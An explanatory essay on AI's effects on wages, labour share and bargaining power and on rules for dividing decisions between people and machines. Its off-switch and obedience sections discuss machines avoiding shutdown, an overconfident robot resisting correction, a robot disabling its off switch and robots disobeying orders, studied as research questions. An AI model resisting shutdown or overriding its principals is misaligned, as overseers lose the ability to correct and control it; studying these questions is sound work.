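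Scientists already partly share the task of choosing problems with AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When exploring directions for research, the scientists often asked the AI what to investigate. When working on a specific question, they typically supplied it and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. This shows how scientists currently divide the work, but neither this study nor the tests of research judgement described earlier settle whether the scientists' own questions are better than the AI's.

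Whether people can keep moving to new tasks depends on how quickly those tasks appear and how quickly AI learns them. In the past, a new technology usually did one kind of work, and people had decades to learn the jobs it created. A general-purpose AI may be able to do many of the new jobs as soon as they exist. For example, as AI took over more programming, people began supervising AI agents, but agents can increasingly supervise other agents.

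More use of AI could also create more work for people, even as its error rate falls. An AI that is wrong in 10 per cent of 1,000 cases makes 100 mistakes, while one that is wrong in 1 per cent of 100,000 cases makes 1,000, ten times as many. But those mistakes are spread over a hundred times as many cases, and a person who checks every case may do more harm than good by overriding right answers. The extra mistakes create useful work only if someone can find them without doing this too often.

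The prediction that people will always find something new to do is difficult to test, because it could still be true if AI took over any particular task. It would be more useful if it named in advance the tasks where people will still contribute, so that researchers could compare results with and without them. Choosing research problems is one reasonable candidate. If AI-chosen problems led to discoveries as valuable as those from human-chosen problems, believers in lasting partnership would have to name another task or accept that the human contribution was shrinking.

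Even if new tasks keep appearing, they may not go to the people who lost the old ones. One mathematician can choose problems for thousands of agents, so a field may need far fewer people to choose problems than it needed to solve them. People could then remain useful as a group even if many individuals did not, and the earnings of those who remained useful would depend on wage rates as well as skill.

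## Comparative advantage, wages and bargaining power

People could have paid work even if machines were better at every task. The reason is *comparative advantage*, which the economist David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain why a country can gain by importing goods that it could make more efficiently itself. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if assigning it to them sacrifices less other output than assigning it to a machine, even if the machine is faster.

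### Care plans and document checks

Suppose a social-care agency has documents to check and care plans to write. In an hour, a machine can check 100 documents or write 50 plans, while a person can check one document or write five plans. The machine could check two documents in the time it takes to write a plan, but the person could check only a fifth of a document in the time they take to write one. The person should therefore write plans. Ten hours of that work produces 50 plans, which saves the machine an hour and lets it check another 100 documents.

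The same numbers limit the person's pay. The agency will not pay more for five plans than it would cost to have a machine write them, which is a tenth of the price of a machine-hour. The person will not write plans for less than they could earn by checking documents, which is a hundredth of that price. An hour of human work is therefore worth between one hundredth and one tenth of a machine-hour. If machines also write some of the plans, it is worth exactly one tenth.

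When a machine-hour costs $200, the person can earn up to $20 an hour. If the price falls to $20, they can earn at most $2. Care plans get cheaper too, so an hour's pay can still buy five of them, but rent and food may cost as much as before. And if training and insuring the person costs the agency $3 an hour, it would lose money even if they worked for free.

The agency can use comparative advantage to decide how to divide the work, but as *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out, comparative advantage doesn't determine wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the comparison with horses, which people still keep for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car.

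### Smith's case for well-paid work

The economics blogger Smith (2024) argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could have good jobs however capable AI becomes, because computing power will always be limited. Suppose a given amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering, while a human doctor produces $200 by seeing the patient. If the AI sees the patient, society gains $1,000 but loses $2,000 of engineering. It is therefore better for the doctor to see the patient, even though the AI would produce five times as much value by doing so.

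This argument holds only while there is more valuable work for the AI to do. If there were enough computing power to finish all the $2,000 engineering jobs, the next best use might be seeing patients, and the doctor would have to compete with the AI. Smith answers that more AI makes society richer, richer people spend more, and their spending raises the value of AI's best uses. So he expects the cost of diverting AI to less valuable tasks to keep rising, however much computing power there is.

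The argument also holds only if the scarce resource is one that AI uses and people do not. Smith accepted that horses lost their jobs because they needed city land and human care, which people could put to more profitable use. AI and people both need energy and land. If data centre owners could always turn more electricity into more AI, they might bid up the price of electricity until other people could not afford fuel or food. Smith thought that governments would probably step in, and that the rising cost of chip factories might limit AI before energy did.

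When Smith republished *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he stressed that he had called the future it describes possible, not certain. He also presented the argument as a reason to limit how much energy and land data centres can use. His optimism therefore depends partly on political decisions, which people can influence only if they still have some power.

### Restrepo and the cost of a replacement

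In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Restrepo (2025) also treats computing power as scarce but concludes that labour's share of income will eventually approach zero. He assumes that computers will be able to do all valuable work with enough computing power, and that the supply of it will grow without limit. He divides work into *bottleneck* tasks, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and *supplementary* tasks, which need not. Energy production might be a bottleneck task and live performance a supplementary one. In his model, machines eventually do at least part of every bottleneck task, while people may keep some supplementary ones.

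For work that both people and machines do, the wage becomes

hourly wage = price of computing power × computing power needed to do an hour of the person's work.

People do best in the task where replacing them takes the most computing power. In the care example, that task is writing plans, because an hour of writing saves a tenth of a machine-hour, while an hour of checking saves only a hundredth. In supplementary work that people keep for themselves, the wage is lower than this formula gives, because employers would use machines if it were higher.

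Restrepo explains why keeping people and machines to separate tasks, as Ricardo's principle might seem to suggest, stops making sense as computing power grows. Suppose every client of the agency needs one document check and one care plan, and its staff can write 500 plans in the 100 hours they have between them. Once the machines have checked 500 documents, further checks are useless without more plans, so the machines have to write plans as well. The table shows what happens as the agency adds machines.

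| Machine-hours | Clients served | Workers' share of income | Clients served for the cost of one hour's wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 33% | 3.3 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 17% | 3.3 |
| 500 | 17,000 | 2% | 3.3 |

An hour's pay always buys the full service for 3.3 clients, so the workers do not get poorer by this measure, but the extra income from growth goes to whoever owns the machines. Without machines, each client would take 72 minutes of human work, and an hour's pay would buy the service for only 0.83 clients. An hour's pay therefore buys four times as much of the service with machines as without, even when the workers' share has fallen to 2 per cent.

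Restrepo proves a more general version of this result. If labour and computing power are the only scarce resources, total wages cannot fall below their level before AI. If they did, a representative group of workers could produce more by moving to a zone without AI and working as they used to. The proof covers workers as a group, so some workers may still lose a great deal. It fails if workers in the zone have to compete with data centres for land or energy, which is the danger Smith recognised.

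Restrepo uses rough estimates of the brain's computing power to gauge how far labour's share could fall. Ten billion people, each at the upper estimate of 10^18 operations a second, would total 10^28. If computers had the same total, labour's share could be at most half, and if they had 100 times as much, at most about 1 per cent. Restrepo puts computers' current capacity at only 10^21, but the gap is a poor guide to when labour's share might fall this far, because a program may need much less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

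Smith and Restrepo disagree mainly about the value of computing power. Smith expects it to keep rising and to raise wages with it, while in Restrepo's basic model it levels off. In another version of the model, where AI does scientific research and improves technology, Restrepo's equations imply that wages also keep rising, but more slowly than output. Smith could therefore be right that people will have well-paid work even if Restrepo is right that their share of income will approach zero.

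### The steps people still do

The usual objection to Restrepo is that some bottlenecks will stay human. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that growth will depend on how much work people can verify, so people "will indeed be missed" and would specialise in setting goals, checking results and taking legal responsibility. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical tasks that remain with people, and finds that labour can then keep a positive share of income even if computing power grows without limit. These arguments mostly change Restrepo's assumption that machines will be able to do everything, so the disagreement is about what machines will be able, or legally allowed, to do.

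Software development provides some of the best evidence that human steps now limit output. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that complete tasks on their own. The table shows the estimated effect of using all of them.

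| Measure of output | Multiple of previous level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues think this is because people still have to review the code and prepare it for release. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value below 1 means extra code is a poor replacement for missing reviewers.

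Suppose code and human review contribute equally to finished software, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If AI doubles the amount of code and the amount of review stays the same, output rises by 21 per cent. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26 per cent. Doubling the code also makes an extra hour of review more than twice as valuable. AI is then a strong complement to labour, and reviewers in a competitive market would earn much more.

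However, Demirer and colleagues infer the human bottleneck from the pattern of results, and other causes could produce the same pattern. A team may release a new version every month however much code it writes, and each release may now contain more improvements. The researchers also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use during the first three months after launch. Perhaps the extra apps were poor, or users had not found them yet. If the limit is how many apps people want, hiring more reviewers would not help, and the bottleneck would not raise anyone's wages.

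Even a real human bottleneck may be temporary. In Restrepo's model, workers can earn a large premium while only they can do an essential task, but their pay drops once machines can do the last such task. Smith describes a similar result from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which labour remains highly complementary to machines until the very end, when wages collapse, though not to zero. A reviewer whose pay has doubled therefore can't take the raise as evidence that her job is safe.

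### What the labour share shows

The labour share, the percentage of income that goes to workers, is at a record low in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports this for businesses outside farming, using a series that goes back to 1947. A Commerce Department measure covers the whole economy but counts only employees' pay and benefits. On that measure, Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of national income.

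These figures show that a growing part of US income goes to people as owners rather than as workers, as Restrepo would expect. But most of the decline in labor's share happened before AI could have caused it. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), an analysis by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that the share was about 63 per cent for much of the late twentieth century and began a sustained fall in the early 2000s. Its fall since the pandemic resembles the falls after earlier recessions.

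The New York economists also found that the recent fall in labour's share came from changes within industries, not from growth in industries that employ few people. AI could cause such changes, but there are other explanations. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), the economist Gregory Daco says the productivity gains behind the latest figures came mostly from older automation, cost-cutting and investment. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* points to workers' weaker bargaining power, the political power of capital and the tax code.

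Part of the change may also come from how statisticians classify income. Tabarrok (2026) notes in *The Labor Share Fell. So What?* that some of what business owners earn by working may be counted as income from capital.

Pay can rise while labour's share of income falls. If an economy grows from $100 to $150 and wages rise from $60 to $75, labour's share falls from 60 to 50 per cent, even though workers earn a quarter more. AI could have raised the value of every hour they worked. To tell whether AI is a complement or a substitute, economists would have to compare pay where firms adopted AI with what it would have been otherwise, which they cannot do with a national average.

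### From income to influence

Workers can keep their pay and still lose bargaining power. Suppose everyone at the care agency goes on strike. With 20 machine-hours, the agency can serve only 667 clients instead of 1,000, so it has good reason to negotiate. With 500 machine-hours, it can serve 16,667 instead of 17,000, so it can ignore the strikers, even though their pay buys the same amount of care in both cases.

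Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can function without people. If AI replaces human work, that dependence would disappear, and votes and consumer choices would have less influence. People would have less money to spend, strikes would do less damage, and governments would lose less by neglecting their citizens.

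Kulveit and colleagues give three examples of how governments depend on people. Governments get much of their revenue by taxing citizens' earnings, so they have a reason to keep those citizens educated and productive. They need soldiers and police, who may refuse orders or stop defending a government that becomes too unpopular. And they need officials and judges, who use discretion in applying the law. AI could generate the revenue, do the policing and interpret the law instead.

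None of this requires AI systems to seek power. A company may replace staff because its competitors have, and a government may automate its army because it fears a rival's. Each decision can be reasonable on its own, and the AI may do exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues believe the combined result could be an irreversible loss of human influence and possibly extinction. In a milder version, people would remain prosperous but have little say in how society develops.

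Their main historical comparison is with *rentier states*, which get much of their income from resources such as oil. These governments need less from their citizens and can use the money to buy the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups. The comparison supports the idea that a government's sources of revenue affect its accountability, but not that depending less on citizens in one way is enough to end democracy. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. But it still taxes its citizens heavily and relies on their work, so it cannot show what would happen if a government needed neither.

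It is therefore plausible that people would lose political influence if the economy needed their work less, but this is much less certain than the arithmetic of wages. The fall in the US labour share, about ten percentage points since the late twentieth century, is a poor test. Americans have kept the vote, but the fall was moderate and the economy would still collapse if half the workforce stayed at home. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a future in which the economy would keep running without those workers.

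### Votes, ownership and law

One objection is that people do not need to work to have political power. Pensioners mostly live on savings and public money, yet politicians compete for their support because they vote. If everyone lived this way, politicians would still need votes to win elections.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but matter less, because politicians would rely on AI to tell them what the law is and which new laws to pass. Taking the vote away would also be easier. A president who loses an election and wants to stay in office needs many soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate, and some will refuse. If machines did those jobs, the president might need only the few people who control the machines. Someone would still have to attempt to seize power, however, and a government that wanted to protect elections could build safeguards while it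 was still accountable to voters.

Ownership could replace wages as a source of income. If labour receives 2 per cent of income and the owners of machines receive 98 per cent, people who each own an equal share of the machines would hardly notice the loss of their wages. Restrepo suggests either paying a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out the returns. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership or redistribution could keep people prosperous, but think redistribution would make them dependent on the state. People who live on government payments can't threaten to strike as workers can, so their only leverage is their vote.

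A government can cut an annual payment more easily than it can take away private shares, and shareholders can vote to replace a company's managers. But shareholders would still need courts to enforce their property rights, and enough understanding of what the company's AI systems were doing to vote sensibly. People who own nothing when their wages fall would have little money to buy shares, so broad ownership would probably require a political decision.

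Law is the remaining safeguard. A constitution can guarantee elections, and legislation can require human judges or give every citizen a share of AI's profits. These guarantees don't depend on anyone being productive, but someone has to enforce them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could make law too complicated for people to follow and reduce the number of people able to refuse an unlawful order. But AI could also explain laws to people who can't afford a lawyer, and developers could build police robots that refuse unlawful orders more reliably than frightened recruits. Much would depend on who sets the robots' rules and who can change them.

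Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these safeguards would protect one another. For example, a rich company can use its profits to influence politicians, then use favourable laws to get richer. But voters can also elect a government that breaks up the company, and Kulveit and colleagues do not show that the harmful cycle will always be stronger than this kind of check.

Another objection is that the process may stall. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If machines never learn to do some essential jobs, the people who do those jobs will keep their bargaining power, and might gain more. However, not everyone would share that power. A society that depended on 10,000 engineers would have good reason to listen to them, but not necessarily to anyone else.

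If bargaining power comes partly from being needed, workers and citizens will have more of it before machines can do their work than after. They can demand secure voting rights, shares in computing power or legal limits on automated policing while employers and governments still depend on that work. If they wait, they will have to rely much more on the goodwill of whoever controls the machines.

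## Rules for deciding who decides

People can lose influence without anyone planning it, but hospitals, companies and public agencies also divide decisions between people and machines on purpose. Engineers, computer scientists and economists have proposed several rules for this. Most depend on whether the person or the machine would decide better, so their recommendations change as machines improve.

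### Levels of automation

The oldest approach divides a machine's authority into levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale in 1978 for operating undersea equipment remotely. At level one, a person does everything. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level seven, it acts and then informs the person, and at level ten it acts without involving the person.

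In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens pointed out that a system can automate each stage of a decision to a different level, so a single number cannot describe the whole system. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it. A hospital program might collect test results and calculate each patient's risk of infection automatically, but only suggest a treatment and leave a nurse to give it. Parasuraman and his colleagues advised designers to consider first how automation would affect people's workload and their awareness of what is going on, then how reliable the machine is and how serious its mistakes would be. They were more cautious about automating choices than analysis, because people who leave risky choices to a machine find it harder to take over when it fails.

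Analysis and choice can be hard to separate. A program that ranks 500 job applications and shows a manager the top ten is officially only analysing information, but in practice it has rejected the other 490 applicants.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) proposed a newer scale based on what the user does. Their example is an agent that has to report on the economic impact of generative AI.

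| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises documents |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the user can edit or take over the agent's part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice, and the user can request changes but not take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants approval for an important step |
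| 5 | Observer | The user can watch, or stop everything with an emergency switch |

The agent has the same model and tools at every level. Feng and colleagues use this to argue that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, and that autonomy does not have to rise with capability. Developers can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every step. By contrast, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues that links greater autonomy to greater capability. A level-three AI is an equal collaborator on that scale but leads the work on Feng and colleagues' scale. A law that banned agents "above level three" would therefore have to specify the scale.

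Feng and colleagues suggest that independent bodies could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. To find an agent's level, testers would give it more and more help until it succeeded often enough. But this test partly measures capability, which the scale was supposed to leave out. An agent may need help because its developers made it ask, or because it isn't capable enough to succeed alone.

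The levels also may not reliably show who has real authority. Feng and colleagues accept that users at level four may approve requests without thinking. They add that an agent that needs one click before it can earn money on its own may be about as risky as one that needs none.

A scale lists ways for people and machines to share a decision but doesn't show which to use. Afroogh and colleagues propose choosing according to a task's risk and complexity. AI would do simple, low-risk tasks alone and work alongside people on complex, low-risk ones. People would supervise AI on routine, high-risk tasks, such as dispensing medicines. On complex, high-risk tasks, people would lead and AI would criticise their decisions. The weakest part of this scheme is the supervision of routine tasks, because someone must watch a machine that is rarely wrong. The 1951 report on air traffic control had already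 concluded that people do this badly.

### Learning to defer

Deferral can divide the work case by case. The simplest method is for a program to pass on any case where its confidence is low. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that this ignores how good the person is. Suppose a program is bad at detecting melanomas that lack the usual dark colour. It should still keep those cases if the doctor is even worse at detecting them. Madras and colleagues therefore proposed *learning to defer*, in which a program learns from the person's record as well as its own. In its general form, the rule is to pass a case to the person if

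person's expected error + cost of asking < machine's expected error.

If the program has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about a mole and the doctor has a 40 per cent chance, the program should decide despite its uncertainty. The doctor should decide about a rash if she has a 4 per cent chance of being wrong and the program has a 10 per cent chance, as long as the six-point reduction in error is worth more than the cost of her time.

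Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a practical way to train a program to either answer a case or defer to an expert. They treat "defer" as one more possible answer, so a program that sorts pictures into ten categories has eleven options. The program is trained on both the right answer and the expert's answer to each case, and learns to defer where the expert is more likely than the program to be right.

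They also explain why a program should learn the task and the deferral rule together. In their example, a very simple program has to classify cases from two groups, and an expert is always right about the larger one. A program trained to be as accurate as possible on its own fits both groups badly. If it can rely on the expert for the larger group, it only has to fit the smaller one. The program that works best with the expert may therefore be less accurate on its own.

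Deferral can also take fairness into account. Madras and colleagues point out that if a doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased program should send the doctor fewer of that group's cases. They tested their method with simulated decision-makers, including very biased and inconsistent ones, because data on real decisions were hard to get. The method made the combined decisions more accurate, fairer or both, but the simulated decision-makers didn't get tired or change their habits when a program started choosing their cases, as real doctors might.

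The need for data is a serious limitation. A hospital would have to know how its doctors did on many similar cases and what the right answers were. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that theoretical work on deferral generally assumes researchers have this information or can collect as much as they need. Even with good data, the best deferral rule can be impossible to compute in practice. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof that this is true in general, so developers have to use approximations.

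The program also cannot use what only the doctor knows about a particular patient. It can learn that she tends to do well on similar cases, but not that this patient's sister phoned her yesterday. If the program is confident and wrong, the doctor never gets the case, because she has full authority over the patients she receives but no say in which ones the program sends her.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) compared deferral with other arrangements in a fact-checking experiment. Online workers judged whether statements were true, with or without seeing an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that each was true.

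| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without seeing the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, after seeing the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Under the best rule, people decided only when the AI put the probability that a statement was true between 33 and 69 per cent. Seeing the AI's estimate made little difference to those decisions, because an estimate near 50 per cent contains little information. Almost all the benefit came from giving each statement to the right decision-maker rather than from people and AI working on it together.

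Agarwal and colleagues then used their earlier results, without running a new experiment, to estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best rule would send far fewer statements to people and would do only negligibly better than the AI alone. This estimate is for ordinary online workers, and the rule might have sent more cases to professional fact-checkers.

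### Prediction for the machine, judgement for the person

Another way to divide a decision is to let the machine predict what will happen and let the person decide how much each outcome matters. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, describe recent AI as a technology that makes prediction cheaper. Prediction is only one input to a decision. Another is *judgement*, their term for working out how good or bad each possible result would be, and they treat it as the human part.

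Suppose an operation relieves a patient's pain 90 per cent of the time but otherwise leaves her permanently hoarse. She should have it if

0.9 × value of relief > 0.1 × harm of hoarseness,

which means that she considers hoarseness less than nine times as bad as relief is good. An accountant might consider it five times as bad and have the operation. A singer might consider it 20 times as bad and refuse. Both can be right, even though the program gives them the same prediction.

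Now suppose a better program can divide 100 such patients into 80 with a 1 per cent risk of hoarseness and 20 with a 46 per cent risk. If the singer is in the low-risk group, she should have the operation, because the limit has risen from nine to 99. If the accountant is in the high-risk group, he should refuse, because the limit has fallen to about 1.2. The program has changed both decisions without changing what either patient cares about. The singer's case also illustrates Agrawal and colleagues' point that better prediction allows people to take options that used to be too risky.

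The division is harder to maintain when there are many decisions. Gans (2017), in slides with the same title, suggests that people's judgement may get worse as they oversee a wider range of situations. Cheaper prediction brings machines into more complex situations, and when nobody has time to exercise judgement, real authority can pass to the machine. Because a manager can't weigh up every loan, a bank builds the manager's judgement into the program by setting a cutoff in advance, such as rejecting anyone with more than a 5 per cent risk of default.

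Value judgements can also enter a program without anyone noticing. If developers train it to predict which patients will cost the most to treat, they have already decided that cost is what matters. A program can also learn to predict people's judgements from their past choices, and it might correctly predict that the singer will refuse an operation with a 10 per cent risk. Assigning prediction to the machine and judgement to the person is therefore not a stable division of skills. If the division lasts, it will be because the patient's own values determine which choice is right for her.

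### When a weaker AI is worth more

The rules so far treat the person's ability as fixed, but someone who expects the machine to do well may stop trying. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models this problem, and in the model a company might prefer a weaker AI to a better one.

In the model, a company has to choose a project, and both an AI and an employee can look for good ones. If the AI succeeds, it picks the company's favourite. The employee's favourite is a little different, though still good for the company. Searching takes effort, and the employee decides how much to put in. When the AI has the final say, the employee's work matters only if the AI finds nothing, so a better AI gives the employee less reason to search.

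Suppose the company's favourite project is worth 100 to it and the employee's favourite is worth 80. In the simplest version of the model, the employee's chance of finding a project is 1 minus the AI's chance. The company can then expect

100 × AI's chance + 80 × (1 − AI's chance) × employee's chance.

| AI's chance of success | Employee's chance of success | Expected value to the company |
|---|---|---|
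| 0% | 100% | 80 |
| 20% | 80% | 71 |
| 40% | 60% | 69 |
| 60% | 40% | 73 |
| 80% | 20% | 83 |
| 100% | 0% | 100 |

The company does better with the AI than without it only if the AI succeeds more than 75 per cent of the time. Below that, the AI's contribution does not make up for the employee's lost effort. The example generously assumes that the employee always succeeds without AI, and the effect could disappear if the employee's effort fell by less.

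Giving the employee the final say is a partial solution. Suppose the AI succeeds half the time and the employee gains 80 per cent as much from the company's preferred project as from their own. The employee's chance of success is then 60 per cent if they have the final say and 50 per cent if the AI does. Athey said in an interview with Miller (2020) that a company might therefore leave people in charge, even when the AI would decide better, so that they pay attention.

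Athey and colleagues also describe an "antagonistic" AI, which motivates people by recommending things they dislike. In Miller's example, a biased hiring manager works with an unbiased AI. The manager might read every application carefully to find arguments against the AI's choices, and could use that extra effort to keep discriminating. More effort helps an organisation only if the person wants roughly what the organisation wants.

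In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters each review 44 job applications and judge the applicants' mathematical ability, which the researcher knew from test scores. Some recruiters had no AI, while others had a weaker, better or perfect one and knew which kind they had. Those with higher-quality AI spent less time on the applications and judged them less accurately than those with lower-quality AI. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference. They improved on the weaker AI's advice, but with the perfect AI they did worse than inexperienced recruiters.

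Agarwal and colleagues found a smaller effect among their fact-checkers. People spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was most unsure. But on average, seeing the AI's estimates reduced measures of effort by only about 10 per cent, and hiding the estimates would have made people less accurate. The two experiments involved different tasks and kinds of workers, so the loss of effort seems to be real but not always large enough to make a weaker AI the better choice.

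The fact-checking results also suggest a simpler remedy than making the AI worse, which is to let it decide alone when it is confident. The best rule does this, and these are the cases where people pay least attention. Letting the AI decide them saves people the effort of checking and leaves them the cases they are more likely to examine carefully. This works less well if the AI's rare confident mistakes are the most dangerous ones.

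### The off-switch game

A machine that can act for itself may also have to decide whether to let a person stop it. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed instead giving the machine the goal of doing what the person wants, while leaving it unsure what that is.

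In the off-switch game, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) states the key assumption that the person, but not the robot, knows how valuable the action is.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot asks a person who always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only if it is good, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot should therefore ask, even though it thinks the action is probably good.

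If the person sometimes makes mistakes, asking is worth less. With an error rate of *e*, the expected value is

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This falls to 2, the value of acting immediately, when the person is wrong 40 per cent of the time. The table shows how the limit changes with the robot's confidence.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of asking a perfect judge | Error rate at which asking stops paying |
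|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should ask only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. This is the learning-to-defer rule with no penalty for asking.

When the stakes are unequal and a rare mistake would be disastrous, even a fairly unreliable person can be worth asking. If the bad outcome is worth −100 instead of −10 and the robot is 95 per cent confident, acting has an expected value of 4.5, and asking is better as long as the person is wrong less than about 34 per cent of the time.

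Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that a robot never loses by letting a perfectly rational person decide, and gains if it is unsure whether the action is good. For a person who makes mistakes, they assume that the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution, and derive

benefit of asking = variance × responsiveness − |expected value| × probability of correction.

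*Variance* measures how uncertain the robot is. *Responsiveness* is how much more likely the person is, on average, to allow the action when it becomes slightly more valuable. The last term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. In the paper's example, a driverless car is taking a toddler to preschool. The car has no uncertainty about what it has to do, and the toddler's decisions would have little to do with whether it was driving safely, so it should not offer the toddler an off switch.

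The same reasoning is dangerous if the machine overestimates its own ability. Suppose a robot estimates that it is right 95 per cent of the time but is right only 70 per cent of the time, and the person is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9 and asking 8.5, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 4 and asking 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct. But developers can't solve this by making machines as uncertain as possible, because a machine with no information about what people want can't choose anything useful to propose.

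The game also treats the person's decision as the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needed elsewhere and then decide for itself. Uncertainty therefore makes a machine defer only while asking the person is the best way to reduce that uncertainty.

### Obeying a mistaken order

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extended this idea to a robot that receives many orders from the same person and gradually learns what she wants. The robot should always obey if her orders are always the best ones for her. But if she sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that acts on a good estimate of her preferences can serve her better than one that obeys every order. As the robot learns, it disobeys more often, until it follows only the orders that are best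 for her.

A person who makes more mistakes has more to gain from such a robot in the long run. But her orders reveal less about her preferences, so the robot takes longer to learn them.

This all assumes that the robot can represent what the person cares about. Suppose a woman tells a program to book a slower and more expensive train because it passes the town where she grew up. If the program considers only time and price, no set of preferences it can represent would make that train the best choice, so it will treat the order as a mistake and book the faster one. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots that lacked relevant features disobeyed too much and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary, but still did better than robots that always obeyed.

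Milli and colleagues suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys its early orders and checks how many it would have followed by its own reasoning. If it would have rejected many, its picture of the person is probably incomplete, and it should keep obeying. They conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

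A machine can also refuse an order without taking over the decision. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a supervisor who tells a robot to carry a crate that is too heavy for it. The robot can try anyway, refuse, or refuse and offer to bring a trolley. Offering the trolley avoids an accident and still lets the supervisor decide how to move the crate.

### Where the rules lead as machines improve

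Suppose a doctor misjudges 5 per cent of cases of a certain kind, and the deferral rule counts her time as equivalent to one extra error per 100 cases. If a program misjudges 10 per cent of them, the rule assigns them to her. If the program's error rate falls to 3 per cent, the rule assigns them to the program, even though she is no worse than before. To keep the cases, she would have to make fewer mistakes, or the hospital would have to find a group of patients for whom she still does better.

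The off-switch game has the same result when a machine's confidence rises for good reason. High stakes can delay the handover to the machine, because a bad enough outcome makes it worth asking a person even when the machine is very unlikely to be wrong. The need to keep people attentive can also delay it, but in Athey and colleagues' model a nearly perfect AI is still given the decision. A developer can still keep a very capable agent at a low level of autonomy, as Feng and colleagues propose, but needs a reason other than performance if the agent would do better alone.

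Decisions are an exception when a person's own preference defines the right answer. If a woman is choosing between a holiday by the sea and one in the mountains, a program that disagrees with her considered answer is wrong by definition. Her expected error is zero, so no improvement could make the program more accurate than she is.

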